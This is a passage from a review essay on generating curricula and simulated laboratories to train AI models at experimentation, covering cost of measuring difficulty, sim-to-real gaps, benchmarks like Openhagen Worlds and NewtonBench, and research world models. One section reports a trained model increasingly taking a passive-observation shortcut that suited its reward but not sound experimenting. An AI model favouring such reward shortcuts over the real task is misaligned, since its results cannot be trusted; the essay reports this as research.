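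Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, recognise this weakness in the score. If luck decides the outcome of a game level, the success rate can stay near one half forever, and the generator will keep choosing that level. They suggest also measuring whether the success rate changes, since it won't on a level that depends only on luck. This is a sensible fix for a game, but it requires more attempts, which are scarce in a laboratory.

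### The cost of measuring difficulty

Suppose a generator needs 10 attempts at each of 1,000 candidate problems, or 10,000 attempts in all. If each simulated attempt takes one second, 1,000 processors finish in 10 seconds. Now suppose each attempt means making and measuring a sample, which takes a week, and 100 laboratory stations work in parallel without a breakdown. The same 10,000 attempts take 100 weeks. Even a week is optimistic, since the powder in Kalyk and colleagues' study needed two weeks in the furnace before anyone could press it into a pellet.

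After almost two years, the generator would know only roughly how hard each problem was. The standard error of a success rate measured over $n$ attempts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.16 for a success rate of one half and ten attempts. A measured rate of 50% is therefore compatible with true rates from about 20% to 80%. Hard problems suffer in another way. If the learner's true success rate on a problem is 10%, it fails all ten attempts with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. The generator would discard about a third of such problems as impossible, even though the learner can sometimes solve them. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 attempts per problem, or 1,000 weeks in all.

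The measurements also go out of date as the learner improves. In Rutherford and colleagues' default settings, the program runs a new search after every 50 rounds of training.

Training takes far more attempts than choosing problems does. Each time POET updates a walker, it tests 512 slightly different versions. With up to 20 courses active at once and 25,200 rounds, one run could involve as many as 258 million attempts. A run took Wang and colleagues about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly one second of core time per attempt. At a week per attempt, the 100 laboratory stations would need about 50,000 years.

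No sensible laboratory would try every problem ten times before choosing one. Human scientists can often choose good problems by estimating their difficulty from what they already know. A generator could do the same if it had a model that predicted success rates well enough. Building that model would then be much harder than designing the rule for choosing problems.

### Starting again

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) write in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* that all methods of this type assume the environment can be reset to arbitrary settings, and that this can be difficult or impossible in the real world.

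A chemist can start again with fresh powder, although the second batch may differ slightly from the first. Choosing the settings is harder, because a curriculum generator in a simulator can set facts that are hidden from the learner. PAIRED places the walls, and ADR sets how slippery the cube is. A chemist can choose a composition and a firing temperature, but not the height of the energy barrier that ions will face in the resulting crystal. If every available problem is too hard, nobody can lower the barrier by 10% to give the learner practice. A supervisor can start a student on a well-known material, but the answer to that exercise is already known.

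A learner that remembers a discovery also can't attempt it afresh. If a system finds that a little chlorine makes a compound conduct much better, it will add chlorine the next time, and its success rate will no longer reflect how hard the discovery was.

If the learner is software rather than a person, developers can partly get around this by saving its state and running ten identical copies, none of which sees the others' results. AdA's training uses a related method. The agent gets between one and six tries at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory from one try to the next. The program wipes that memory before the next task.

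In a laboratory, ten copies of a model working on the same problem would use ten times as much equipment to make one discovery. Once someone publishes the result, later models may learn it from the literature before they attempt the problem. A model can still improve by repeating a sorting exercise, which takes very little compute, but repeating a discovery is useful mainly for checking that it was right.

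### Not knowing a number and not knowing the model

When OpenAI randomized the friction of a simulated cube, it knew that friction mattered but didn't know the exact value of that parameter. Randomization works if the ranges include some combination of settings that makes the simulator similar enough to the real world. Scientists are often in a worse position, because they don't know which model is true.

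The conductivity of a simple solid electrolyte depends on temperature roughly as

$$\sigma T = C\,e^{-E/kT},$$

where $\sigma$ is the conductivity, $T$ is the absolute temperature, $E$ is the energy barrier that the ions must cross, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $C$ is a constant for the material. If this formula holds, a simulator can randomize $C$ and $E$, and a learner can practise working out the barrier from measurements.

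But a pellet consists of many grains pressed together, and the boundaries between grains can also slow the ions down. The crystal might also change its structure partway through the temperature range. In either case, there may be no single pair of values for $C$ and $E$ that fits the measurements. A learner that had trained on every possible pair would probably still report a barrier, but an incorrect one.

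Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues studied this kind of mismatch in robots in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024). They assume that no choice of settings makes the simulator match reality, and they consider randomization unlikely to succeed then. In one test, a robot arm had to push a puck to a target. The usual approach, training a control policy in the simulator and then running it on the real arm, failed in all six trials.

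They then used the same simulator to train a set of exploratory behaviours that would push the puck around and produce varied data. They ran these on the real arm and used the data to train it to do the task, which worked in all six trials. They say this is because collecting useful data takes less precision than doing the task.

This is encouraging for science because it suggests a learner could pick up good experimental habits in a simulator that is wrong about the material. How far the result extends is uncertain. There were only six trials, and the method's theory still requires the simulator to resemble reality in certain ways. The researchers also knew in advance what counted as success and could push the puck again in very little time.

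A simulator's model could itself be treated as a parameter. Jiang and colleagues point out in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that one could, in principle, number every possible environment and treat the number as one more setting. For the electrolyte, 1 could mean a perfect crystal, 2 a pellet with resistive grain boundaries and 3 a crystal that changes structure. A generator could then vary the model just as ADR varied friction. This would help scientists choose between explanations they already have, but not find one that nobody has thought of, because someone has to write each model into the simulator first.

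### Skewed beliefs about chance

A curriculum changes how often the learner meets each kind of situation, usually on purpose, but this can leave the learner with false beliefs about how common those situations are. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trains on many icy roads because ice is difficult. If the car can't see the ice in advance, whether a road is icy is aleatoric, meaning a matter of chance from the car's point of view. The car may then learn to assume that ice is common and drive slowly in fine weather.

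They demonstrated the effect with a game in which the learner must cross up to eight rooms and then eat an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points when correct, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. A learner with no further information should always choose the banana, which earns $0.3\times 10=3.0$ points on average, compared with $0.7\times 3=2.1$ for the apple. A regret-based curriculum kept switching the correct fruit to whichever one the learner was getting wrong. The learner trained this way did worse than one trained on random problems with the true odds.

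In a driving game with invisible ice, the same curriculum showed the learner too little ice instead of too much, probably because clear tracks offered more reward to lose, so mistakes on them produced more regret. So it may be hard to predict which way a curriculum will skew a learner's beliefs.

The researchers addressed this by letting the curriculum choose icy tracks but calculating the result of each action as if ice were as common as it really is, given what the learner had seen so far. This raised the average score from 543 to 616 with realistic amounts of ice, and from 43 to 195 when 40% of the track was icy. The method requires knowing the true frequency of ice. In this test it also used a second simulator, which the program repeatedly reset to the exact physical state of the first.

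This type of skew is harmless if the learner can work out the hidden fact from what it observes. It can do damage when the fact is truly random or too expensive to find out, and laboratories have many facts of the expensive sort. Suppose that 10% of pellets are badly pressed and always give a low reading, and that 20% of good pellets also read low because the material really is poor. A low reading then means a bad pellet with probability

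$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.2}\approx 0.36.$$

Now suppose a curriculum makes half of the pellets bad, because those are the confusing cases. In training, a low reading means a bad pellet 83% of the time. A learner that picked up this rate would attribute low readings to bad pellets far too often and dismiss good evidence about the material. Correcting the error would require knowing how often pellets really are bad, and laboratories rarely publish their failures in a usable form.

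### Can language models write new worlds?

Jiang and colleagues argue that learning in a fixed simulator must eventually level off, however well a program chooses the settings, because the simulator covers only what its designers decided to simulate.

AdA, for example, levelled off after about a month. A larger network or set of tasks had let it handle a wider range of tasks. Hughes and colleagues think that with ten times as much computing power, AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. They expect POET to level off too, once its walkers can cross every terrain its parameters can produce.

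The proposed way out is to search the space of computer programs, since a program can describe any simulated world at all. Most random programs don't run, however, and most of those that do run describe nothing of interest. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the environment $m$ that maximises

$$\text{learning potential}(m) + \text{difference from earlier environments}(m) - \text{distance from seed tasks}(m),$$

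with adjustable weights on the last two terms. People supply the seed tasks, which keep the search near problems that they care about. When this proposal appeared in 2022, it came without a working system.

Language models have since made the idea practical, because they can write working programs that resemble things people care about. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Zhang and colleagues had language models write new environments as code, relying on what the models had learned about what people find interesting.

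Mitsides and colleagues turned this into a curriculum for Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. Their program picks a level that the learner solves at least half the time and gives a language model the learner's results on it. The language model describes a suitable next level and writes the code for it. One early level gave the learner tools and workstations to help it make iron armour. Once the learner did this well, the language model wrote a version with less help and a larger goal.

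The learner's average score in the full game was 48.6, about 17% higher than that of the best competing method. The learner defeated two kinds of late-game enemy in 15% and 11% of games, while the other methods never defeated either. Its success rate across the training levels stayed near 50%.

The researchers also tested the language model without giving it any information about the learner. The average score fell to 41.1, about the same as with no curriculum. The gain therefore depended on feedback from a learner that took two billion steps in the game, and not just on the language model's general knowledge. A laboratory could easily pay for the language model but not for that much feedback.

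*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) automates the scoring as well. Its system writes office-style tasks for language-model agents, along with the data, tools and verifier for each task. It defines a valid solution before it builds the environment. In one task, the agent must find out whether a company's Asian suppliers are delivering on time. The system creates records of 96 relevant deliveries, 78 of them on time, and a policy that requires 90%. It also adds a misleading policy that sets an 85% threshold for something else. The correct answer is that the suppliers fall short, at 81.25%, and a program can check this because the system created the records.

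The system produced 600 tasks in under ten hours, and a batch of 50 costs about $100 to $200. It also makes tasks easier if they are of a kind that a model solves less than 30% of the time, and harder if the model solves that kind more than 80% of the time.

In one set of tasks, 57% looked hard for a strong model. That figure fell to 39% after Noronha and colleagues' system repaired or discarded faulty tasks, so many of the "hard" tasks had been broken. The researchers could tell hard tasks from broken ones because they had the intended solution to check against. When a real synthesis keeps failing, there is no such solution, and the material could be either difficult or impossible to make. The system still relies partly on a language model's judgement for open-ended tasks.

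Language models have thus greatly relaxed the first requirement, a space of problems that someone can write down. A language model can write new rules, goals and starting conditions, whereas POET was limited to eight numbers. Language models also now do much of the automatic scoring, provided the system can fix the answer in advance. These systems still need attempts and resets that use few resources, and they have both because their worlds are software.

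The simulator's match with the real world is still just as important. The levels for Craftax all run on the game's existing engine, and Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that their language model can't invent new physical laws or mechanics. A language model with more freedom could add cracks to a battery simulator that lacked them, which would answer part of the complaint about fixed simulators. But it would have to take their behaviour from published work or established physics. If those didn't settle how cracks behave in a new electrolyte, the simulator would contain a guess, and someone would have to crack real pellets to check it.

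## Can simulated laboratories teach a model to experiment?

The most direct way to bring curriculum generation to science is to simulate the investigation as well as the material. A program generates a small world with a hidden fact, and a model has a limited number of experiments to find it. The world doesn't have to match any real material, because the aim is to teach the model how to experiment. If good experimental habits carry over to real research, even a battery simulator that doesn't model cracks could provide useful practice.

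Current models could benefit from practice at experimenting. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents across eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary results in only 26% of cases.

### One contaminated sample among 32

Lorup (2026) built 27 families of these worlds in *Openhagen Worlds*. In the easiest version of one family, exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated. The model can pool any set of samples and test the pool, and the test is positive if the pool includes the contaminated sample. The model must name the contaminated sample after at most five tests.

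Five yes-or-no results can distinguish at most $2^5=32$ cases, so each test has to halve the number of samples that remain. The model has to test 16 samples first, then 8 of the remaining 16, and so on. If it starts with 8 samples and the result is negative, 24 remain, but the last four tests can distinguish only 16 of them, so the model will have to guess.

In other families, the model has to find a fault in a circuit, a reaction mechanism, a rule about number triples or a chain of cause and effect. In every family, the program randomly chooses a hidden system and gives the model the goal, the permitted experiments, the budget, all or some of the results so far and the complete scoring rule, including how close a numerical answer must be. The model runs experiments one at a time and then submits a final answer. A verifier compares this answer with the hidden truth and gives a reward of 1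 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model also gets 0 if it exceeds its budget.

Publishing the scoring rule matters because a model could otherwise fail by misjudging what the designer wanted. Lorup also rejects worlds where the permitted experiments can't determine the answer. Other researchers had found that problem in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a set of hand-made worlds with unusual force laws.

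### The entrance test for each level

A generated world may seem to test reasoning even though a model could pass it by habit or luck. Lorup therefore has several scripted programs play 64 versions of each difficulty level before accepting it.

One program, an ideal reasoner, keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the evidence and always runs the experiment that divides the list best. It must succeed at least 75% of the time, which shows that the level is solvable. Another program follows the best plausible strategy that doesn't reason from evidence, such as testing things in a fixed order. It may succeed at most 25% of the time, and programs that use specific shortcuts may succeed at most 35% of the time. All 178 levels in the collection passed these tests.

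This avoids some of the work of measuring difficulty, because the scripted programs can show that a level is solvable and hard to cheat before any learner attempts it. But the ideal reasoner needs a complete list of hypotheses, which the designer can supply only because they wrote the world, and which nobody could supply for a new electrolyte.

In some of the worlds, choosing experiments well also matters little. Lorup ran every permitted experiment in a fixed order and gave the results to the ideal reasoner. This solved at least 98% of problems about telling reaction mechanisms apart, where the analysis is the hard part, but only 2% to 28% of problems about number rules, where a good choice of experiments is essential.

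### How well do current models experiment?

Lorup tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, on 84 of the harder "frontier" problems. Flash solved 32 at its default reasoning effort, with a limit of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per step. It solved 57 at maximum effort, with a limit 24 times as high. The ideal reasoner solved 79. Much of Flash's apparent lack of experimental skill was therefore due to limits on its reasoning. The score of 32 was also low partly because Lorup had tuned these problems to be hard for Flash at its default setting.

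OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of the same problems. It had the most trouble with long campaigns, in which a model must answer eight or more questions about one hidden system. The questions share a budget that is too small to investigate each one from scratch. Old results disappear from view, so the model has to write down what it will need later. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 8 of 14 campaigns, and the ideal reasoner completed 13.

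Lorup then tested the model on still longer campaigns and examined 32 failures. In all 32, the model had used up its experimental budget, but in 29 it had left space in its notebook unused. It had often used experiments to rediscover facts it had forgotten. Making the hidden system more complicated caused it little trouble by itself. Keeping a good laboratory notebook doesn't depend much on the chemistry, so it is among the more plausible skills to teach in a simulator.

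### Training on successful attempts

Lorup also used the worlds to train a small model with nine billion parameters. In one study, the model played many worlds and then trained on its own successful attempts, with some successes from stronger models added later. On new problems from the twelve discovery families it had practised on, its success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%.

On three families that Lorup had kept out of training, the success rate rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. This is the more interesting result because it tests the model on new kinds of problems, but each of the three families closely resembles one used in training. For example, finding a counterfeit coin by weighing is much like finding a contaminated sample by pooling. Success rose in two of the families and stayed at zero in the third. With only three families, the average gain could be due to chance.

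Part of the improvement came from learning to give valid commands. At the start, the model ended 59% of its contaminated-sample attempts without giving one. Its success rate in that family rose from 33% to 80%, mostly because it fixed this problem. It gained 3.4 percentage points across the other eleven training families and did not improve on the simulated physics problems.

The model also learned almost nothing in families where it had never succeeded, because it had no successful attempts of its own to learn from. By the last round of training, it could solve three quarters of the easiest number-rule problems but none at the levels that counted for the evaluation. A curriculum generator is supposed to prevent this by supplying levels of intermediate difficulty.

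In one family, training made the model a worse experimenter. Some of its questions asked for the joint effect of two causes. The reliable method was to intervene on the system and see what changed, but the model could also estimate the effect from passive observations. It took this shortcut in 5 of 23 attempts before training and 19 of 24 afterwards. The shortcut works only 7% to 16% of the time, well within the entrance test's limit, but the model's success rate on these questions was about as low, so the shortcut was a reasonable strategy for it, though it would be a poor one for a competent experimenter. Lorup recommends training on a successful attempt only after checking that it includes the important experiment.

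### Practice at replicating experiments

In the other training study, Lorup trained a model with reinforcement learning on simulated replication projects. The model receives a claim about a treatment, the original data, a log of problems in the laboratory and a budget. It must analyse the data, design and run a replication, and then retain, revise or reject the claim, or say that the evidence is insufficient.

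A common mistake is to treat results as independent when they aren't. If researchers put a drug in the water of four cages, each holding five mice, the experiment has four independent units, not twenty, because the mice in each cage share water. Analyzing all twenty mice as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The model makes eight attempts at each project, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If two succeed, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the successes with a weight of 0.75 and discourages the failures with a weight of −0.25. The average of the squared weights is

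$$\frac{2(0.75)^2+6(-0.25)^2}{8}=0.1875=p(1-p),$$

with $p=0.25$. This is the learnability score again.

The run used 384 projects, or 3,072 attempts, and took 9.4 hours on one graphics processor. Lorup decided before training began that the official version would be the final one, after 16 updates. The tests below become gradually less like the training.

| Test | Before training | After 12 updates | After 16 updates |
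|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated replications | 22.1% | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Simulated comparison of two instruments | 14.1% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Broader data-analysis benchmark (score out of 1) | 0.501 | 0.628 | 0.605 |
| Workflows using published cancer-biology data (score out of 1) | 0.447 | 0.586 | 0.454 |
| Benchmark questions using real data | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The model became much better at new replication projects, the kind it had practised. It didn't get better at deciding whether two laboratory instruments were interchangeable, though both tasks involve designing and interpreting measurements. When Lorup replaced a third of the replication projects with instrument comparisons, the model's success rate on instrument comparisons rose to 33%, and its rate on replications was 58%. The model seems to have learned each kind of investigation mostly by practising it.

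The model improved on the broader benchmark by finishing more of the questions. The share it answered in the required format rose from 81% to 98%, but its accuracy on questions it answered both before and after training stayed at about 64%. On the published cancer data, most of the early improvement had disappeared by the end of training. The declines may be noise, since the workflows come from only three experiments and there are just seven real-data questions. Even so, there is no clear sign that more simulated practice made the model better with real data. Lorup had prepared a separate test on real replication data but had not yet looked at the results.

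Flash scored 0.849 on the broader benchmark and 0.895 on the cancer workflows without any of this training. It was allowed longer answers than the small model, but the gap between them is large. For this kind of work, starting with a better general model helped far more than specialised practice.

The replication study is more encouraging in two respects. Its verifier only checks that the model's decision follows from the data under the laboratory's rules, which doesn't require knowing whether the treatment works. A similar reward could therefore work with real experiments, though it would reward sound procedure rather than discovery. The study also needed far fewer attempts, partly because a language model starts with a good deal of knowledge. If each attempt took a week, 100 laboratory stations would finish them in about 31 weeks, compared with 50,000 years for one run of POET.

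### Worlds made from real data and documents

The results of a simulated experiment come from a formula someone wrote. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses published scientific datasets instead. A language model proposes a hypothesis about a dataset by filling in a template. A program then runs a reference analysis and keeps the task only if the analysis works and gives a finding that a verifier can check.

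Their system, SciDisco, also rewards intermediate progress. It turns each reference analysis into a hidden chart of steps, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking whether the result is robust. Some steps must come before others. With $N$ steps, the learner earns $1/(N+1)$ for each one and the same amount for a correct final submission. A learner that completes three of four steps before going wrong therefore earns 0.6. If only the final answer were scored, it would earn nothing, and its useful steps would get the same reward as its mistake.

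Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. Its score for forming hypotheses from datasets rose from 20.0 to 35.2, the highest of the models they compared. Its score on business data analysis, which resembled the training less, rose from 12.4 to 17.8. In a separate test on data-science tasks, imitating good analyses raised the success rate from 32.4% to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning brought it to 49.5% when whole attempts were scored and 56.3% when individual steps were scored.

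This is good evidence that checkable steps make training more effective. But the model practises only on existing data, so it never has to decide what to measure. It also gets no reward for a sound analysis that matches no step on the hidden chart. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers thought impossible. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on the consensus would probably have discarded this result. A reward based on a reference analysis would have the same weakness, unless the reference happened to include Shechtman's discovery.

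Technical documents can supply a wider range of situations. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a system that turns these documents into interactive simulators. One language-model agent designs the possible actions, observations and scoring, and another writes the code. In a typical task, the learner might test a chemical process before changing its settings. The team keeps a simulator only if a strategy using the information available to the learner outscores both doing nothing and acting at random.

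That is a looser entrance test than Lorup's, since it doesn't require that an ideal reasoner succeed or that specific shortcuts fail. The looser test probably makes it much easier to cover many subjects. The K2 Team's account of the pipeline doesn't include a measurement of how much experimental skill a model gains from it.

In the team's other science tasks, as in AutoGym, problems that looked too hard were often broken. Most commonly, the reference solution and the verifier computed the answer in the same way, with the same mistake, so the verifier accepted the reference solution and rejected every correct answer. A simulated electrolyte could have the same fault if the program that produced the measurements and the program that marked the answers used the same wrong theory.

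### Altered laws of physics

A model that already knows physics may answer from memory without doing any useful experiments. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses altered versions of physical laws. In each of its 324 tasks, which cover 12 areas of physics, an agent chooses experiments and must recover a hidden equation.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives the example of a world where gravity follows

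$$F = \frac{G'm_1m_2}{r^{1.5}}$$

instead of the usual law with $r^2$. Doubling the distance between two bodies would normally divide the force by 4, but here it divides the force by $2^{1.5}\approx 2.8$. An agent could find the exponent by measuring the force at two distances, provided it didn't assume that it already knew the answer. In harder tasks the law is more complicated and sits inside a larger system, so the agent can't measure the force directly.

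Lorup notes that reasoning models reached 70% to 100% accuracy in the easiest setting, but only two exceeded 6% in the hardest. *NewtonBench* tests whether a model can discover a law under these conditions, but does not train it to do so. The laws are new to the model, but the researchers made them by altering familiar equations. *DiscoverPhysics* objects that such benchmarks usually give the model the relevant variables, and so leave out the conceptual part of discovery.

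*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also asks models to find laws that explain withheld real-world observations better than published formulas do. Nobody, including the task's designer, has to know the best law, because candidates can be ranked by how well they explain the observations. Models had some success, but they often failed to pick the best of the laws they had proposed. Since the task uses existing data, it tests how well models explain results but not how well they choose experiments.

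### From simulated pulleys to the Physics Olympiad

The clearest transfer from a simulator is to written exams. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) used a program to assemble random arrangements of blocks, pulleys, springs and other objects. A physics simulator computed how they moved, and the program turned the results into questions, such as how fast a block would be moving after three seconds. A model earned a reward if its answer was within 5% of the simulator's.

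After training on about 6,400 questions, a model with 32 billion parameters improved from 19.8% to 25.2% on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The test had only 77 problems, so this gain amounts to about four more correct answers. The model also improved on other physics exams and slightly on mathematics, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Across five models, the gains on the Olympiad problems ranged from 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

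Another model trained on the simulator's questions scored 40.0% on the Olympiad problems. A version of the same model that other researchers trained on more than 5,000 real physics questions scored 38.6%. The difference is about one problem, which suggests that simulated questions can be roughly as good for training as real ones.

The quality of the exercises mattered. A model could answer some questions correctly while ignoring part of the arrangement. Prabhudesai and colleagues found these by removing or fixing parts of each arrangement and rerunning the simulation, then discarded the roughly 15% of questions whose answers didn't change. Their smallest model improved from 5.7% to 13.2% with this filter, but only to 7.1% without it.

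Bisht and colleagues cite this study when they recommend simulators as verifiers for training AI scientists. The study supports using simulators to generate physics exercises, but the trained models answered questions and ran no experiments. The researchers also tried training the smallest model on reverse questions, which give the result and ask for a hidden quantity such as a block's mass. These are closer to what an experimenter does, but they raised the model's Olympiad score by only 0.2 points. That is mildly discouraging, although Olympiad problems may be a poor test of that skill.

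### Are methods of inquiry general?

The case for simulated laboratories rests on the idea that good methods work in many subjects. Halving the possibilities is as useful for finding a faulty component as for finding a contaminated sample, and chemists and biologists both need to count independent units correctly.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from simulated physics puzzles that a model can learn to experiment in simulation. One language model experiments with a puzzle, and another studies the first model's successes and failures and writes reusable advice. Neither model's weights change. Advice from easier puzzles raised success on a harder catapult puzzle from 11% to 44%.

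Some of the advice that the system wrote about the catapult could apply more widely. One note, to start by dropping the object from a low height, is useful only for catapults. Another is to repeatedly halve the range instead of adjusting in small steps when a small change makes the result jump unpredictably. Someone choosing a firing temperature for an electrolyte could use the same advice. We don't know whether the system would apply it there, because all the puzzles in this transfer test came from one simulator.

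The main objection to simulated laboratories is that the designer already knows the answer, so the model is only doing exercises. That alone doesn't make the exercises useless, since chemistry students also repeat experiments with known results, and some go on to do original research.

A stronger version of the objection is that a simulator can produce only the kinds of error its designer built into it. Lorup made versions of the contaminated-sample problem in which one or two test results were wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly all of them, but the instructions stated how many results were wrong. In a real laboratory, nobody tells the experimenter how many pellets are badly pressed, or whether the pellets are the problem at all. A designer could hide the number of wrong results, but their cause would still be one already in the simulator.

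Bisht and colleagues suggest that simulators could supply some of the practical knowledge missing from published papers, including knowledge of failures. This seems doubtful for their own example, which is that certain recipes for garnet electrolytes tend to produce unwanted compounds. Experienced researchers know this, but the published instructions don't mention it. A simulator would show it only if someone had programmed it in or if it followed from the physics already in the simulator. Records of real failures are a more obvious source. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did.

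To test whether simulated practice helps with physical experiments, researchers could train one of two copies of a model in simulation, give both the same laboratory and budget, and compare what they find. Lorup, Xu, Prabhudesai, Chandra and their colleagues report no such test. Their evaluations use simulations, existing data or written questions. The nearest evidence is still the robot arm of Wagenmaker and colleagues, which used exploratory behaviours learned in a simulator to collect useful data about a real puck.

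Even a system that fully succeeded in that test would only have learned to experiment well on questions people set. The K2 Team has gone further and simulated a research community, in which ten AI researchers choose from about 1,500 "open problems", form collaborations and compete to publish first. The problems are open only within the simulation, where an automated conference checks the answer in each submitted paper before a referee reads the argument.

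## Can a learned model replace the missing simulator?

People wrote all the simulators described so far, but nobody understands a living cell, or the boundary between an electrolyte and an electrode, well enough to write an accurate simulator of one. Laboratories do have records of past experiments, and a program can learn from those. A research world model predicts the result of an experiment without running it.

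Each record describes the starting conditions, the change somebody made and the result. To build a world model, developers either train a model on the records or put them in a language model's prompt. A learner then proposes new experiments, the world model predicts their results, and training uses the predictions as rewards. The learner can make thousands of attempts without anyone running an experiment.

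### Predicting the results of AI experiments

AI research is the easiest field to test this in, because the experiments are software and usually end in a single score. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine research environments, such as training a particular small language model from scratch or making a finished model run faster. Each record gives a change to a standard recipe and how much it helped or hurt. Producing the records took 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor per record.

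The researchers had Claude Opus 5 predict the results of changes that were not in its records. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Across five environments, the model averaged 0.51 with no records in its prompt and 0.77 with records from the same environment. In one environment, just 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

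Records from other environments also helped, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five environments that involved training language models from scratch. Two standard statistical methods scored only 0.36 and 0.25 with the same records. Such methods can mislead when a past improvement is already in use. For example, changes involving a training algorithm called Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so a method that averages similar past results predicted that a Muon variant would improve a model called Nanochat. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Claude predicted almost exactly how much worse, even without any records.

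More accurate predictions helped the model choose better experiments. When it picked three experiments out of 16, records from the same environment reduced its average shortfall from the best available result by 58%. In a longer test with 24 picks over eight rounds, the records increased the best improvement found by 15.8%.

Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one environment. The worst model with records scored 0.64, higher than the best model without them, which scored 0.62. This suggests that a science wanting a research world model should start by collecting comparable records. Electrolyte researchers would find that hard, given their inconsistent measurements and unpublished failures.

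### Training on predicted results

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used predictions like these to train a 27-billion-parameter model to propose experiments. The model suggests changes to the recipe for a small language model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each change would help. The researchers estimate that running all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run, at 45 GPU-hours each, would cost over $16 million. Their method used 200 real experiments and cost about $56,000, including the training.

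They then ran the trained model's proposals on tasks it had not trained on, with different model sizes or amounts of training. The score is the number of bits a language model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The table gives the average reduction per proposal for ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit.

| Proposer | Average improvement | Proposals that made things worse |
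|---|---|---|
| Before training | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real records | 6.2 | 29.6% |
| After training on predictions | 17.1 | 39.2% |

A fairly small model had therefore learned to propose better experiments than the much stronger model that predicted its results. This is good evidence that a model can learn something real from predicted rewards. However, most of the advantage came from the Qwen3 family of models. Without that family, the average improvement was 4.4, compared with at most 3.1 for any other method. On NanoChat, the trained model's proposals made results slightly worse on average.

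The researchers also repeated the training without any Qwen3 data. The new proposer still achieved an average improvement of 53.7 on Qwen3, against 21.6 for the best alternative, so it had learned something that carried over to an unfamiliar model family. But it was choosing experiments after people had fixed the goal and listed the settings it could change.

### Virtual cells

Biologists want a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell responds when they interfere with it. A common test is to turn one or two genes up or down and have the model predict the activity of thousands of others.

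Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately crude rules. In one test they used an experiment in which other researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the rest. The rule they had to beat simply adds the two separate effects:

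$$\hat{y} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing},$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the activities measured with gene A or gene B turned up, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity in untreated cells. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

The sum can't predict interactions, where two genes together have an effect that their separate effects wouldn't suggest, and scientists would often be most interested in those. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore also compared the models with a rule that predicts no change from untreated cells, and none of the models found interactions better than that rule did.

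For genes whose effects were not in the training data, no deep-learning model consistently made better predictions than the average response or a simple linear model. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on data from the same type of experiment in another cell line. Training on large collections of data from undisturbed cells helped only slightly. As in AI research, records of similar experiments seem to have been more useful than a larger model.

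The main objection was about scoring, as in the 2025 reply *Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics*. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that several newer comparisons use scores on which the larger models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's apparent accuracy depends on the score used. It tested six prediction models and three simple baselines on cells from unfamiliar donors. For all nine, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was above 0.9, but the 50 genes they predicted would change most overlapped with the actual top 50 by only about 35%. The overlap matters more to a scientist choosing which gene to study next. In another test, on unfamiliar drugs, two of the methods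 predicted the direction of a gene's change correctly about 81% of the time, but the changes they predicted were less than a third of the real size.

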